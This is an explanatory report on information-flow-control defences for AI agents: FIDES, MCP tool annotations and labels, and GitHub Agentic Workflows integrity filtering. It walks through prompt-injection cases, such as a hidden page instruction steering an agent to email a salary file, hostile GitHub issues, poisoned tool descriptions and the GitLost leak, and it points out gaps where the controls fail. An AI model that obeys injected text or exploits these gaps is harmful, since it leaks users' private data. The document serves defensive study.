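FIDES can avoid this choice by keeping the page out of the main model's context. The idea comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The main model plans the work and calls the tools but reads no untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code holds the text in variables, which the main model refers to by name.

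Agent Framework uses this pattern by default. The web-summary task would then run as follows:

1. The agent fetches the page. FIDES stores the text in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the main model's context, which remains trusted and public.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The hidden instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for opening the salary file.
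3. FIDES labels the summary untrusted and stores it in a second variable.
4. The main model calls the email tool with Ana's address, which came from the user's request, and the second variable as the body. The framework substitutes the text when it makes the call.

The main model never receives the instruction, so the instruction cannot lead it to the salary file. Costa and colleagues point out that the attacker could still spoil the summary by injecting text that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty one.

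Whether the email in the last step goes out depends on the policy. The paper's version can require the decision to send and the recipient's address to come from a trusted context while leaving the body unrestricted, so the email to Ana passes. In the release, `accepts_untrusted=False` covers the whole call, and according to Microsoft's announcement, such a tool will not run if any of its inputs comes from an untrusted source. To get the summary to Ana without an approval, a developer would have to leave that setting off and rely on the cap and the hidden page. Other designs put a separate rule on each argument.

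The research version of FIDES hides less than Willison's pattern. It puts data in a variable only if the data's label is stricter than the context label. With an email, the main model might receive a trusted timestamp while the subject and body stay hidden. Once the context is untrusted, hiding more untrusted text would gain nothing, so FIDES passes it to the model directly.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the hidden text. Suppose the user wants to email Ana only if the page announces a price rise. The main model could open the variable, but this would make the context untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question instead, with software that restricts its output to those two values. They add the answer's type to its label and rank types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from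 a fixed list to free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no affect a privileged call. The page's author could decide whether Ana gets an email, but could not redirect it to someone else.

This is a form of endorsement limited to one bit per question, although an agent that asks many questions lets more bits through. There is little evidence yet on how well it works. Costa and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* lists it as a future possibility.

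### Labels that name readers

Costa and colleagues also define confidentiality labels that list who is allowed to see the content, because a private label does not record this.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see those figures. After reading both emails, the agent drafts a reply to Marco. The permitted readers of the draft are

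{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. This case involves no attacker, and the label guards against an ordinary mistake by the model. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out. The label is cautious, since it would also stop a reply that only thanked Marco for his message.

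If the system always limited recipients to the permitted readers, Alex could not deliberately share a document with someone new. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages therefore makes an exception when the context is trusted, because no outsider's text could have prompted the message. When the context is untrusted, the system sends the message only if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content, and otherwise asks a person. Security researchers call this robust declassification, meaning that an attacker cannot trigger the exception.

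Agent Framework's three levels cannot represent the case of Priya and Marco. Both emails and the reply would be private. An email tool capped at private would send the sales figures to Marco, and one capped at public would block every reply. Microsoft carries reader lists in a prototype gateway for MCP servers.

### Tools that nobody has labelled

When FIDES was released in May, it treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. Microsoft asked developers in its announcement whether they wanted a stricter default, and the later documentation lists the default as untrusted and public. The documentation also says that a result with no label of its own inherits the label of its inputs, but it doesn't explain which rule applies when the two conflict.

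Under the new default, a tool the developer forgot to annotate fails closed for integrity but not for secrets, although the documentation says it "fails closed rather than open". If a developer adds a payroll lookup to the web-summary agent and forgets to label it, FIDES marks the salary as untrusted and public, and an email tool with only a public cap will send it to anyone. Hiding the result in a variable does not prevent this, because the main model can put the variable in an email without reading it.

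An email tool that rejects untrusted input would block the message, but only because FIDES wrongly treated the payroll system as an untrusted source. If the developer later corrected the integrity label but still left out the confidentiality label, the tool could send the salary.

A developer can change the default confidentiality to private. Forgetting to label a tool would then block calls to public sinks, including the email to Ana if the fetch tool is the unlabeled one. This causes more interruptions, but the developer learns of the mistake from a blocked call instead of a leak.

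### One untrusted item restricts the rest of the run

When the main model reads untrusted text directly, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text from the context. Microsoft lists this among the release's limitations. Engineers call it over-tainting because the untrusted label also spreads to actions that the text did not influence.

An unnecessary call can have the same effect. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user named a Slack channel but the agent listed all the channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so the context became untrusted too, and the agent failed the task.

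Microsoft is considering labels for single messages, and labels that weaken when the framework compresses a long conversation. Weakening labels this way is risky because a summary of a hostile page can still contain the page's instructions. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and co-workers that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. FIDES could accommodate this method but does not use it.

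By default, FIDES blocks a call that breaks a policy. With the setting `approval_on_violation`, it instead requests a person's approval, naming the tool and the label that caused the violation. But Microsoft argues that approving an agent's actions one by one scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. Over-tainting reintroduces many of these requests. In an untrusted context, the label in the request is the same whether the agent is emailing Ana a summary or a phishing link, so the person has to judge the message itself.

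FIDES also has a dry-run mode that tracks labels and logs the calls it would have blocked, but lets every call run. Developers can use it to count false alarms before they turn on enforcement. It is less useful for finding missing labels. If FIDES has marked the payroll lookup public, an email containing the salary breaks no confidentiality rule and leaves no warning in the log.

### What the formal guarantee covers

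Costa and colleagues show that the algorithm in their paper can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that no tool call directly carries private data to a public place. To define it, take one particular sequence of tool calls and let g be its effect on all the stored data. Two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, are low-equivalent if their public parts are identical, written d₁ =_L d₂. The sequence satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such pair,

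d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

If someone changed the figure in the salary file and the same calls ran again, everything public would be the same.

The property does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent reads a private file and then decides whether to continue, someone who can see its calls may learn something about the file. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. They say that once an agent had called any tool that might read private data, it would in effect be unable to use any tool that might write to a public place.

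The guarantee also requires correct labels and a complete account of what each tool might read or write. The user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions must be trustworthy. MCP servers supply their own tool descriptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a malicious server. The mathematics treats the model as deterministic, although deployed models usually vary their answers, and it ignores side channels such as timing. The guarantee applies to the paper's algorithm, and Agent Framework's code may differ from it.

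### The AgentDojo tests

Costa and colleagues tested their research version on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing each one with every injection task in the same environment. They used the benchmark's Tool Knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Most runs used GPT-4o, and some used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They report averages over five runs.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. "Checks" means the policies were enforced. Variable passing hides all untrusted data and has no quarantined model to read it. The count of successful injections excludes cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged. The percentages are the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

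| Design | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variable passing, with checks | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

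The paper overstates the result when it says that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Even the first version of AgentDojo had 629 pairings of task and attack, so the agent's 152 successful attacks would be a minority. FIDES without checks still let 21 attacks through, because the main model could open a variable and read the injection, but the checks stopped them.

The first two rows show how much over-tainting reduces task completion. With GPT-4o, adding checks to the ordinary agent cut its average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks averaged 50%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16, mainly because o1 used the variables more reliably. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss of utility modest, but with GPT-4o,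 FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

FIDES did worse than the checked ordinary agent in the travel environment. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing private leaks, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score, while GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1 instead of GPT-4o, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

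A better model cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. When the agent opens the file, the context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks the payment, as intended. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent reads during the task.

FIDES with checks completed about half of the tasks, and attacks did not reduce that share. When FIDES blocked a call, it notified the model, which could often continue with the user's task.

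AgentDojo counted three successful injections against FIDES with checks, all in Slack. Costa and colleagues reported zero because they excluded these three. In the cases they reclassified, FIDES had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the injection had only changed some text. A user might still object to a message that an attacker had altered.

The researchers also labelled every field targeted by the benchmark's injection tasks as untrusted, so every injection arrived already marked. The tests therefore show what the checks can do with accurate integrity labels, but not how often developers would get the labels right. Microsoft's announcement and documentation give no comparable results for the Agent Framework release.

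### Changes since June 2026

The label scheme appears unchanged since June, but Microsoft has fixed several weaknesses in how the code applies it. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's notes for October and November.

- Version 1.20, on 2 October, made FIDES apply security labels to newly discovered MCP tools before the agent could call them.
- Version 1.21, on 8 October, added a warning about CodeAct, a feature in which the model writes a program that calls the tools. FIDES cannot enforce its policies on some tools used this way.
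- Version 1.25, on 7 November, made FIDES refuse a call if the tool's policy is invalid. It also stopped FIDES from retrieving hidden text until the policy has approved the call.
- Version 1.26, on 13 November, made FIDES treat replayed messages cautiously if they have no record of their origin. It also tied each approval to the exact stored call that the person approved, and let applications label messages that come from sources other than tools, such as memory.

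These fixes suggest that earlier versions could sometimes apply a label too late or accept a faulty policy. An agent built on the May release would need to upgrade to get the fixes.

On 17 November an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the `agent-framework` package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to the Python Package Index, a public site for sharing Python software. Both contained code that ran whenever Python started and sent the developer's credentials to an outside address (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026). FIDES could not have blocked this theft, because the code made no tool calls. FIDES is in a separate package, `agent-framework-core`, and the malicious versions used the genuine copy of that package.

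The index has removed both versions, and 1.26.0 is the last clean release. Microsoft (2026) also took the project's code repository offline as a precaution and said on 25 November that it had no confirmed date for restoring it. Until the repository is back, developers cannot get Microsoft's sample FIDES agents or report bugs there.

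## Passing labels between servers, gateways and clients in the Model Context Protocol

FIDES attaches and checks its labels inside one program, but an agent that uses MCP usually depends on several programs from different companies. In MCP, the client is the application that runs the agent and connects to the servers. GitHub's server can check whether a repository is private, but the client controls whether the agent's next call goes ahead. The server therefore has to pass that information to the client, and the client may have to pass it on to a second server, such as one that posts messages.

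MCP has no standard provenance label. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how agent frameworks add a tool's response to the model's context without validating it. The protocol does have standard hints about what each tool does, a draft proposal for labelling data, and a general-purpose metadata field that Microsoft and GitHub have used in a working prototype.

### Four hints about a tool's behaviour

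A client first asks each server for a list of its tools. Since March 2025, each entry can include four true-or-false hints.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | true | Show a warning |
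| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The last hint, `openWorldHint`, comes closest to a provenance label. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that the other three mostly help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call, while `openWorldHint` also matters after the call because it concerns what the output might contain. In the web-summary example, a client could treat the session as untrusted after the fetch tool runs.

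But the hint describes a tool rather than a particular result, so it has the same limitation as a SAMOS annotation. Its meaning also depends on where the server runs, since "outside" might mean beyond the user's computer or beyond the company's network. The maintainers recommend treating anything that counts as external for that tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, points out that `openWorldHint` also merges two risks. The hint is true both for a web search, which brings untrusted text in, and for an email tool, which sends data out. No hint marks a tool that reads private data. A client therefore can't apply Willison's test for data theft using the hints alone.

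The default values are cautious. A client should treat a tool without hints as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These defaults matter because many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 194 servers that offered tools and found that 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. About 59% of the 2,766 tools had no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 (18%) of the 1,856 tools in another sample. A client that followed the defaults strictly would have to treat most tools as dangerous, and the maintainers acknowledge that many clients are less strict.

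### Why the specification treats the hints as untrusted

The server's author writes the hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. According to Dumbris, Visual Studio Code's Copilot skips its confirmation for tools marked read-only, so a false hint can remove the user's only chance to object.

When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display name.

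As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. This works well for companies that run their own servers, because they can check the code behind the hints. A client could still safely accept a hint from a server on the internet if the hint makes the client more careful, because a server could gain a lot by falsely describing its tool as harmless but little by falsely describing it as destructive.

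The maintainers say that in practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed. The compromise relies on a distinction between installed and trusted servers, which these clients don't make.

### SEP-1913: labels on requests and results

Changes to MCP start as Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let a server label the data it returns. A summary in *SEP-1862* (Morrow, 2025), a related proposal, lists five fields for results:

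- `sensitiveHint` grades how sensitive the data is, as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint` applies the existing hint to a result instead of a tool.
- `maliciousActivityHint` flags suspected malicious activity.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

Requests can also include annotations, so a client can pass the session's label to the next server. Dumbris gives three rules for combining annotations. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a true-or-false field becomes true for the session if it is true for any piece of data, and attributions accumulate. The first two rules are the same kind of join that FIDES uses, and the third adds a list of origins.

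In the web-summary attack, the page would arrive marked as open-world and the salary file as private and highly sensitive. The session would then have all three marks and a record of both sources. A client could refuse to send private data to open-world tools, which would block the email to the attacker. It could also name the web page when asking the user for approval, which FIDES does not do.

The same rule would stop the user from emailing the salary file to an accountant, because the fields do not record who may see the data. Since sensitivity never falls, any exception has to come from the client's policy or the user.

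SEP-1862 addresses tools that are safe with some arguments and risky with others. Before making a call, the client would send the arguments to a new method, `tools/resolve`, and the server would return hints for that specific call. GitHub's server could then report that a `get_file_contents` call would read a private file before the call ran. SAMOS could get that information in advance only if someone split the tool in two. This method adds an extra exchange with the server, which clients may skip when the answer would make no difference.

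A developer writing as gyorgy argues in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that neither proposal changes whom the client has to trust, because a server that puts false information in its list of tools can also put it in a label. That is true, but many injections come through honest servers. In the GitHub attack, the stranger wrote the issue and GitHub's server delivered it unaltered, so a correct label from that server would have helped.

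Both proposals were still drafts in April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to study them. Morrow and Reichel lead the group, which can make recommendations but not binding decisions. The group's open questions include whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. In late November, neither proposal was on the protocol's list of accepted and final SEPs.

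The next specification is due on 30 March 2027. Under the regular timetable in Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), a proposal must be final and merged two and a half months before a release, which would mean mid-January. It first needs approval from the core maintainers, a finished reference implementation and, if it changes how the protocol behaves, a conformance test. SEP-1913 is therefore unlikely to make the March release. The following release is planned for September 2027.

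### Labels in the metadata field

Developers can send labels without waiting for a new specification, because MCP messages already have a field called `_meta` where clients and servers can add their own metadata. Each key normally begins with a prefix based on a domain name, to prevent clashes. The maintainers encourage people to try out ideas in `_meta` first and return with evidence from real use. For example, software was using `_meta` to send trace identifiers, which let engineers follow a request through several systems, before the maintainers documented the practice as a standard.

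Microsoft's 2026 prototype puts integrity and confidentiality labels in the `_meta` field of both tool calls and results. It uses JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a structured message, to show what each label covers. The path `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.content` means the call's `content` argument.

In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to post a message in a Teams channel saying that a new model will be announced on Friday. The request as a whole is labeled untrusted and public. The message text has its own label, which marks it as trusted and lists the two people who may read it. The team and channel identifiers have no labels, so they inherit the request's label.

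Labels also spread upwards from a part to its container, unless the container has an explicit label. In the example, the whole request is explicitly labelled public, so it keeps that label even though the message inside is restricted. A policy that checks only the top-level label would miss the restriction, so the policy has to check the label of the argument that will be disclosed.

Servers can use the same field to publish a policy for each tool. Microsoft writes these policies in Rego, a language for access rules. The client runs the policy on a proposed call and its labels to determine whether to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.

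### What GitHub's server labels, and what it trusts

Microsoft and GitHub added labels to the GitHub MCP server. Users turn them on by adding `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels` to the server's configuration. The documentation for the server's labelling code, *Package ifc*, gives a reason for each choice.

| What the tool returns | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commits in a public repository | untrusted | public |
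| Files and commits in a private repository | trusted | private |
| Issues | untrusted | same as the repository |
| Logs from automated builds and tests | untrusted | same as the repository |
| Names of branches and tags | trusted | same as the repository |
| List of collaborators | trusted | always private |
| Security alerts | untrusted | always private |

Choosing some of these labels takes detailed knowledge of GitHub. For example, the user's own profile is labelled private because the result includes their number of private repositories. A repository search is labelled private if any match is private, which protects the project names that the SAMOS replay left unlabelled. The private label doesn't list who may read the data, so the client looks that up through GitHub when the data is about to leave.

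Each list of search results gets a single label, whereas SEP-1913 would allow a label for each item. According to the documentation, labelling one item public would be misleading because once several items share the agent's context, the agent can copy any of them anywhere. Separate labels become useful when the client can keep the items apart, as FIDES does with variables.

The riskiest choice is to trust files in private repositories. The reason given in the documentation is that only collaborators can change them, but a collaborator may be a contractor, or may copy in a library written by strangers. The agent could also quote a hostile public issue in a code comment while fixing a private library. A rule against posting private data in public would not block that change, and the quoted text would be labelled as trusted in a later session.

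Microsoft says that the prototype treats issues in private repositories as trusted, but under the documentation's safer rule, issues are always untrusted because an attacker may control their contents.

### The context label in Copilot CLI

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for the labels, which a setting called `FIDES_IFC` enables. It keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to each new call as the top-level label.

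In the GitHub attack, the stranger's issue makes the context untrusted and public. If the agent then opens a private file, the context becomes untrusted and private, and Microsoft's policy prevents the agent from posting anything in public. The policy checks writes, so the agent can still read private code to investigate a public bug report, which the SAMOS replay would prevent. Microsoft says tasks confined to public repositories run without interruption, so a hostile issue could still sabotage the public project, as with SAMOS.

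So far, Copilot CLI enforces policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools and for none on other MCP servers. These gaps matter because one unchecked tool can be enough for an attack. The MCP maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. An agent that can run any command can send data out without using the GitHub server.

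### Deciding whether a Teams message may go out

Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages, with its exception for trusted contexts, makes the decision in this order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, get the list of channel members from the Teams server and compare it with the people who may read the message. If every member may read it, allow the message.
3. If some members may not, ask the user. The question lists the identifiers of the people who would gain access.
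4. If the policy cannot reach a decision, for instance because the membership list is unavailable, deny the message.

In the example about Friday's announcement, the context is untrusted, so the first rule does not apply. The client lets the message go out if the channel contains only the two permitted readers, and asks for approval first if there is a third member.

The first rule, the exception for deliberate declassification, applies only in a trusted context, because otherwise an attacker could use it too. Suppose Alex, the user in Microsoft's business example, asks the agent to deal with unread email, and one message contains an instruction to post the quarterly sales figures to a channel for all staff. The email makes the context untrusted, so the agent cannot use the exception. Some channel members are not allowed to see the figures, so the policy requires confirmation from Alex.

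This makes the declassification robust, because an attacker's text can trigger a question but cannot answer it. Alex could still answer wrongly. The sample question contains only user identifiers, which few people would recognise. Microsoft suggests that a client could show where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access to what.

Labelling a context as trusted rules out an attack only if the label is correct. If a contractor adds a file containing an instruction to a private repository whose files are labelled trusted, an agent that uses both GitHub and Teams could read the file and post its contents to any channel without asking. The wrong integrity label from the GitHub server would then cause a leak through the Teams server.

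The exception also does not protect against the model's own errors. In Microsoft's example of Priya and Marco, the agent might accidentally send Marco sales figures from Priya's email. If the company labelled email between colleagues as trusted, a policy like the one for Teams would allow this without asking for confirmation.

Variables create a less obvious gap. Suppose the client hides a long email thread in a variable and has a quarantined model summarise it. The thread contains both the sales figures and an attacker's instruction to include them in the summary. The main model never reads the thread, so its context remains trusted. When it posts the summary to Teams, the sample policy allows the message at the first step, without checking the label on the text. The attacker chose what the message disclosed, though not whether it was sent. A policy could close this gap by allowing the message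 at that step only when both the context and the text are trusted.

Even a correct decision applies only to the channel's current members. Someone who joins later may be able to read the old messages.

### Adding labels to servers that have none

Most MCP servers do not send labels. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that can sit in front of these servers, add labels to their results and publish policies for their tools. It already supports some tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers, which give agents access to email and Teams.

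To add another server, someone has to describe the structure of each tool's output, so that labels can refer to parts of it. For each tool, they also have to write a Python function that computes the result's labels from those of the arguments, and either write a Rego policy or choose a built-in one.

In the random sample from the MCP registry, the median server had eight tools, one in twenty had about 46 or more, and the largest had 300. An agent with five servers of median size would need 40 labelling functions and 40 policy decisions, and this work has to be redone when a tool's behaviour changes. Output descriptions would usually be missing, since only 234 of the 1,856 tools in the sample declared one.

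Microsoft suggests using the existing hints to save some of this effort. A gateway could always allow tools that are read-only and closed-world. It could allow read-only, open-world tools when all their arguments are public, and send destructive tools to a person for review. The second rule would stop the web-summary agent from fetching a web address with the user's salary hidden in it. If the client labelled each argument with the context label, the rule would also block all web searches after the agent opened the salary file.

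However, these three rules do not cover the email tool. Sending an email adds a message without deleting anything, so the tool is neither read-only nor destructive. As the agent's most important sink, it would still need its own policy. A tool with no hints counts as destructive by default, so the agent would need approval every time it used one. In the registry sample, that would apply to 59% of tools.

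Microsoft also proposes that gateways infer labels. A gateway could assume that every argument may influence the result, then mark results from open-world tools as untrusted and those from tools that require a login as private. This would sensibly label results from many online services, but it would not mark the salary file as private if the file tool read it from the user's own disk, which requires no login.

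### Clients and servers that do not cooperate

Because the labels are in `_meta`, a client that does not recognise them can continue to work as before. That makes them easy to introduce, but they also fail open, because the client ignores the label, adds the untrusted text to the model's context and runs the next call. The MCP maintainers say the main limitation of `_meta` is that off-the-shelf clients will not act on a key they do not know.

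Microsoft's gateway still depends on the client. Its `eval_policy` tool runs a policy and returns a decision, but the client has to call the tool and obey the decision. A gateway that itself blocked calls, as SAMOS does, would protect users of any client. To keep a context label, it would have to track which calls belonged to the same conversation, but MCP's maintainers have removed sessions from the protocol. The client could send the current label with every request, as Copilot CLI does, but the gateway would then rely on the client again. Running a separate gateway for each conversation would avoid that reliance, but would not cover tools built into the client.

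A client that supports labels needs a rule for results that arrive without them. Treating these results as untrusted and private is the safest choice, but it would block a lot of ordinary work until more servers supply labels or someone configures a gateway for them.

Dishonest servers are harder to handle. A server can publish a policy that allows everything, and in the Teams example, the server that the policy is meant to control also supplies the list of channel members. A company can reduce this risk by writing the policies itself at the gateway. Dumbris adds that a gateway can monitor a server's hints for suspicious changes.

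Labels on results also don't cover the other text a server supplies. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* identifies three ways a server's text can enter the model's context: tool descriptions, argument descriptions and tool responses. Microsoft's prototype labels only the responses. A malicious server could put an instruction in a tool description, which the agent would read before any labelled result arrived. The context would still count as trusted, so the Teams policy would allow the resulting message without asking the user.

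## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a gateway that filters by author, and the GitLost leak

GitHub Agentic Workflows enforces its labels in the gateway, whereas Microsoft's prototype relies on the client to enforce them. The gateway gives each issue, comment and commit a trust level, based mainly on its author, and removes anything below a chosen minimum before the model can read it. With the default settings, an agent working on a public repository would not receive a stranger's issue like the one in the 2025 GitHub attack.

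This filter controls what the agent reads but does much less to control what it publishes. In July 2026, Noma Security showed an agent in this system posting a private file as a public comment. Noma called the leak GitLost.

### How a workflow runs

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. Agentic Workflows puts an agent inside such a job. The owner describes the task in plain language in a Markdown file, with settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions job. GitHub (2026) opened a public preview on 11 June and suggests using the product to sort issues, analyse failed tests and update documentation. The jobs start automatically, so a user may not be present to confirm each tool call.

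GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the precautions around the agent. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment, behind a firewall that limits its internet access. It can reach MCP servers only through the gateway, which runs in a separate container and starts the servers itself. The gateway also holds the real credentials, according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, a detailed reconstruction of Noma's attack. The same filter applies to GitHub's command-line tool.

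### Five levels of integrity

The levels come from GitHub's records of who wrote an item and what the maintainers did with it. GitHub Next, the company's research group, describes the scheme in the article *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, and GitHub's reference documentation gives the details.

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
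| `approved` | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that do not come from an outside copy of the repository; everything in private repositories; trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | Content by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, such as an issue from someone with no connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Content by users whom the owner has blocked |

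The owner sets a minimum with `min-integrity`, and the gateway removes every item below it from the results of GitHub calls. A minimum of `approved` lets through approved and merged items. The gateway removes blocked items even when the minimum is `none`.

If the owner doesn't set a minimum, it defaults to `approved` for a public repository, and a private one has no filter. These defaults came with the release of 17 March, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. At first, workflows that logged in as a GitHub App (an identity for software rather than a person) bypassed the minimum on public repositories. GitHub closed this gap four days later, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

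Because a stranger's issue never enters the context, it does not cause the over-tainting seen in FIDES. However, at the default minimum, an agent that sorts new bug reports would miss every report from an ordinary member of the public. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for sorting community issues and `none` for detecting spam. For spam detection, it also advises owners to review the agent's output before applying it.

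An author's standing is also only a rough guide to where the text came from. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's message into a comment, or a trusted bot quotes one, the message gets the level of whoever posted it. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post malicious comments at the `approved` level. Every issue in a private repository also counts as `approved`, even though the labels that GitHub's MCP server sends to other clients mark all issues as untrusted.

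### How maintainers override a level

Maintainers can raise or lower the level of a particular item. One way is to attach an issue label, which is GitHub's name for the short coloured markers that people use to sort issues. The owner lists in advance which issue labels count as approval and which as refusal. The owner can also list trusted and blocked users. The gateway works out the author's base level and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

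1. If the author is a blocked user, the item is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it drops to `none`.
3. If the author is a trusted user, the item rises to at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise the item keeps its base level.

An optional feature does the same with emoji reactions. A thumbs-up from someone at the `approved` level or above raises a comment to `approved`, and their thumbs-down lowers it, by default to `none`. Disapproval overrides every kind of promotion, and blocking overrides everything.

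Suppose a newcomer posts a crash report on a public repository. The minimum is `approved`, the approval label is `human-reviewed` and the refusal label is `needs-security-review`.

| Event | Rule that applies | Level afterwards | Does the agent receive the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer opens the issue | Base level | `none` | No |
| A maintainer adds `human-reviewed` | Approval label | `approved` | Yes |
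| Another maintainer adds `needs-security-review` | Refusal label | `none` | No |
| The owner blocks the newcomer | Blocked user | `blocked` | No |
| A maintainer removes `needs-security-review` | Blocked user | `blocked` | No |

This is endorsement, but it happens earlier than in FIDES, where the user judges a pending tool call. A GitHub maintainer judges the text before any agent has read it, and can do so during ordinary work on the project. The maintainer still has to recognise an injection that reads like a normal request. GitHub's reference page on filtering does not specify whether an approval still applies if the author later edits the issue.

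Automation can undermine the approval labels. In one of GitHub Next's examples, an agent sorts issues and labels them, and GitHub Next's example list of approval labels includes `triaged`. If an owner combined the two and let the agent read strangers' issues, an injected instruction could make the agent attach `triaged` to the attacker's issue. A second agent with a stricter minimum would then receive the issue as approved. Owners can avoid this by letting only people apply approval labels.

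Another gap affects the setup steps that run before the agent starts. A proxy filters their GitHub calls by minimum level and repository, but it does not apply the lists of blocked users, trusted users, approval labels or refusal labels. If a setup step saved a blocked collaborator's comments to a file for the agent, the proxy would treat those comments as approved.

The gateway logs each item it removes, along with the tool, the author and the reason. An owner can start with a strict minimum and use the log to see what the agent is missing.

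### Read and write rules on sets of tags

The levels are a simplified interface to a more general model, Decentralized Information Flow Control (DIFC). In DIFC, the agent and every resource it might use each have an integrity label and a secrecy label (GitHub's term for a confidentiality label). Each label is a set of tags. Secrecy tags name the restricted sources the data came from.

Write S(a) and I(a) for the agent's secrecy and integrity tags, and S(x) and I(x) for those of a resource x. The rules are

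read x only if S(x) ⊆ S(a) and I(x) ⊇ I(a)

write to x only if S(x) ⊇ S(a) and I(x) ⊆ I(a)

The agent can read an item only if the agent already has all of the item's secrecy tags and the item has at least the integrity the agent requires. The agent can write to a destination only if the destination has all of the agent's secrecy tags and requires no more integrity than the agent has.

Take an agent that may read a company's private payroll repository and requires approved content. Its secrecy label is {`payroll`} and its integrity label is {`approved`}. The company also has a public repository for its website.

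| Action | Secrecy tags of the resource | Integrity tags of the resource | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payroll file | {`payroll`} | {`approved`} | Allowed |
| Read a stranger's issue on the website | {} | {} | Refused, because the issue lacks `approved` |
| Write to a payroll file | {`payroll`} | {`approved`} | Allowed |
| Comment in public on the website | {} | {} | Refused, because the destination lacks `payroll` |

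The system can give merged content both tags, {`approved`, `merged`}, to rank it above approved content. The agent in the table could read merged content but not write to a place that requires both tags, so it could not put its own work directly into the main branch.

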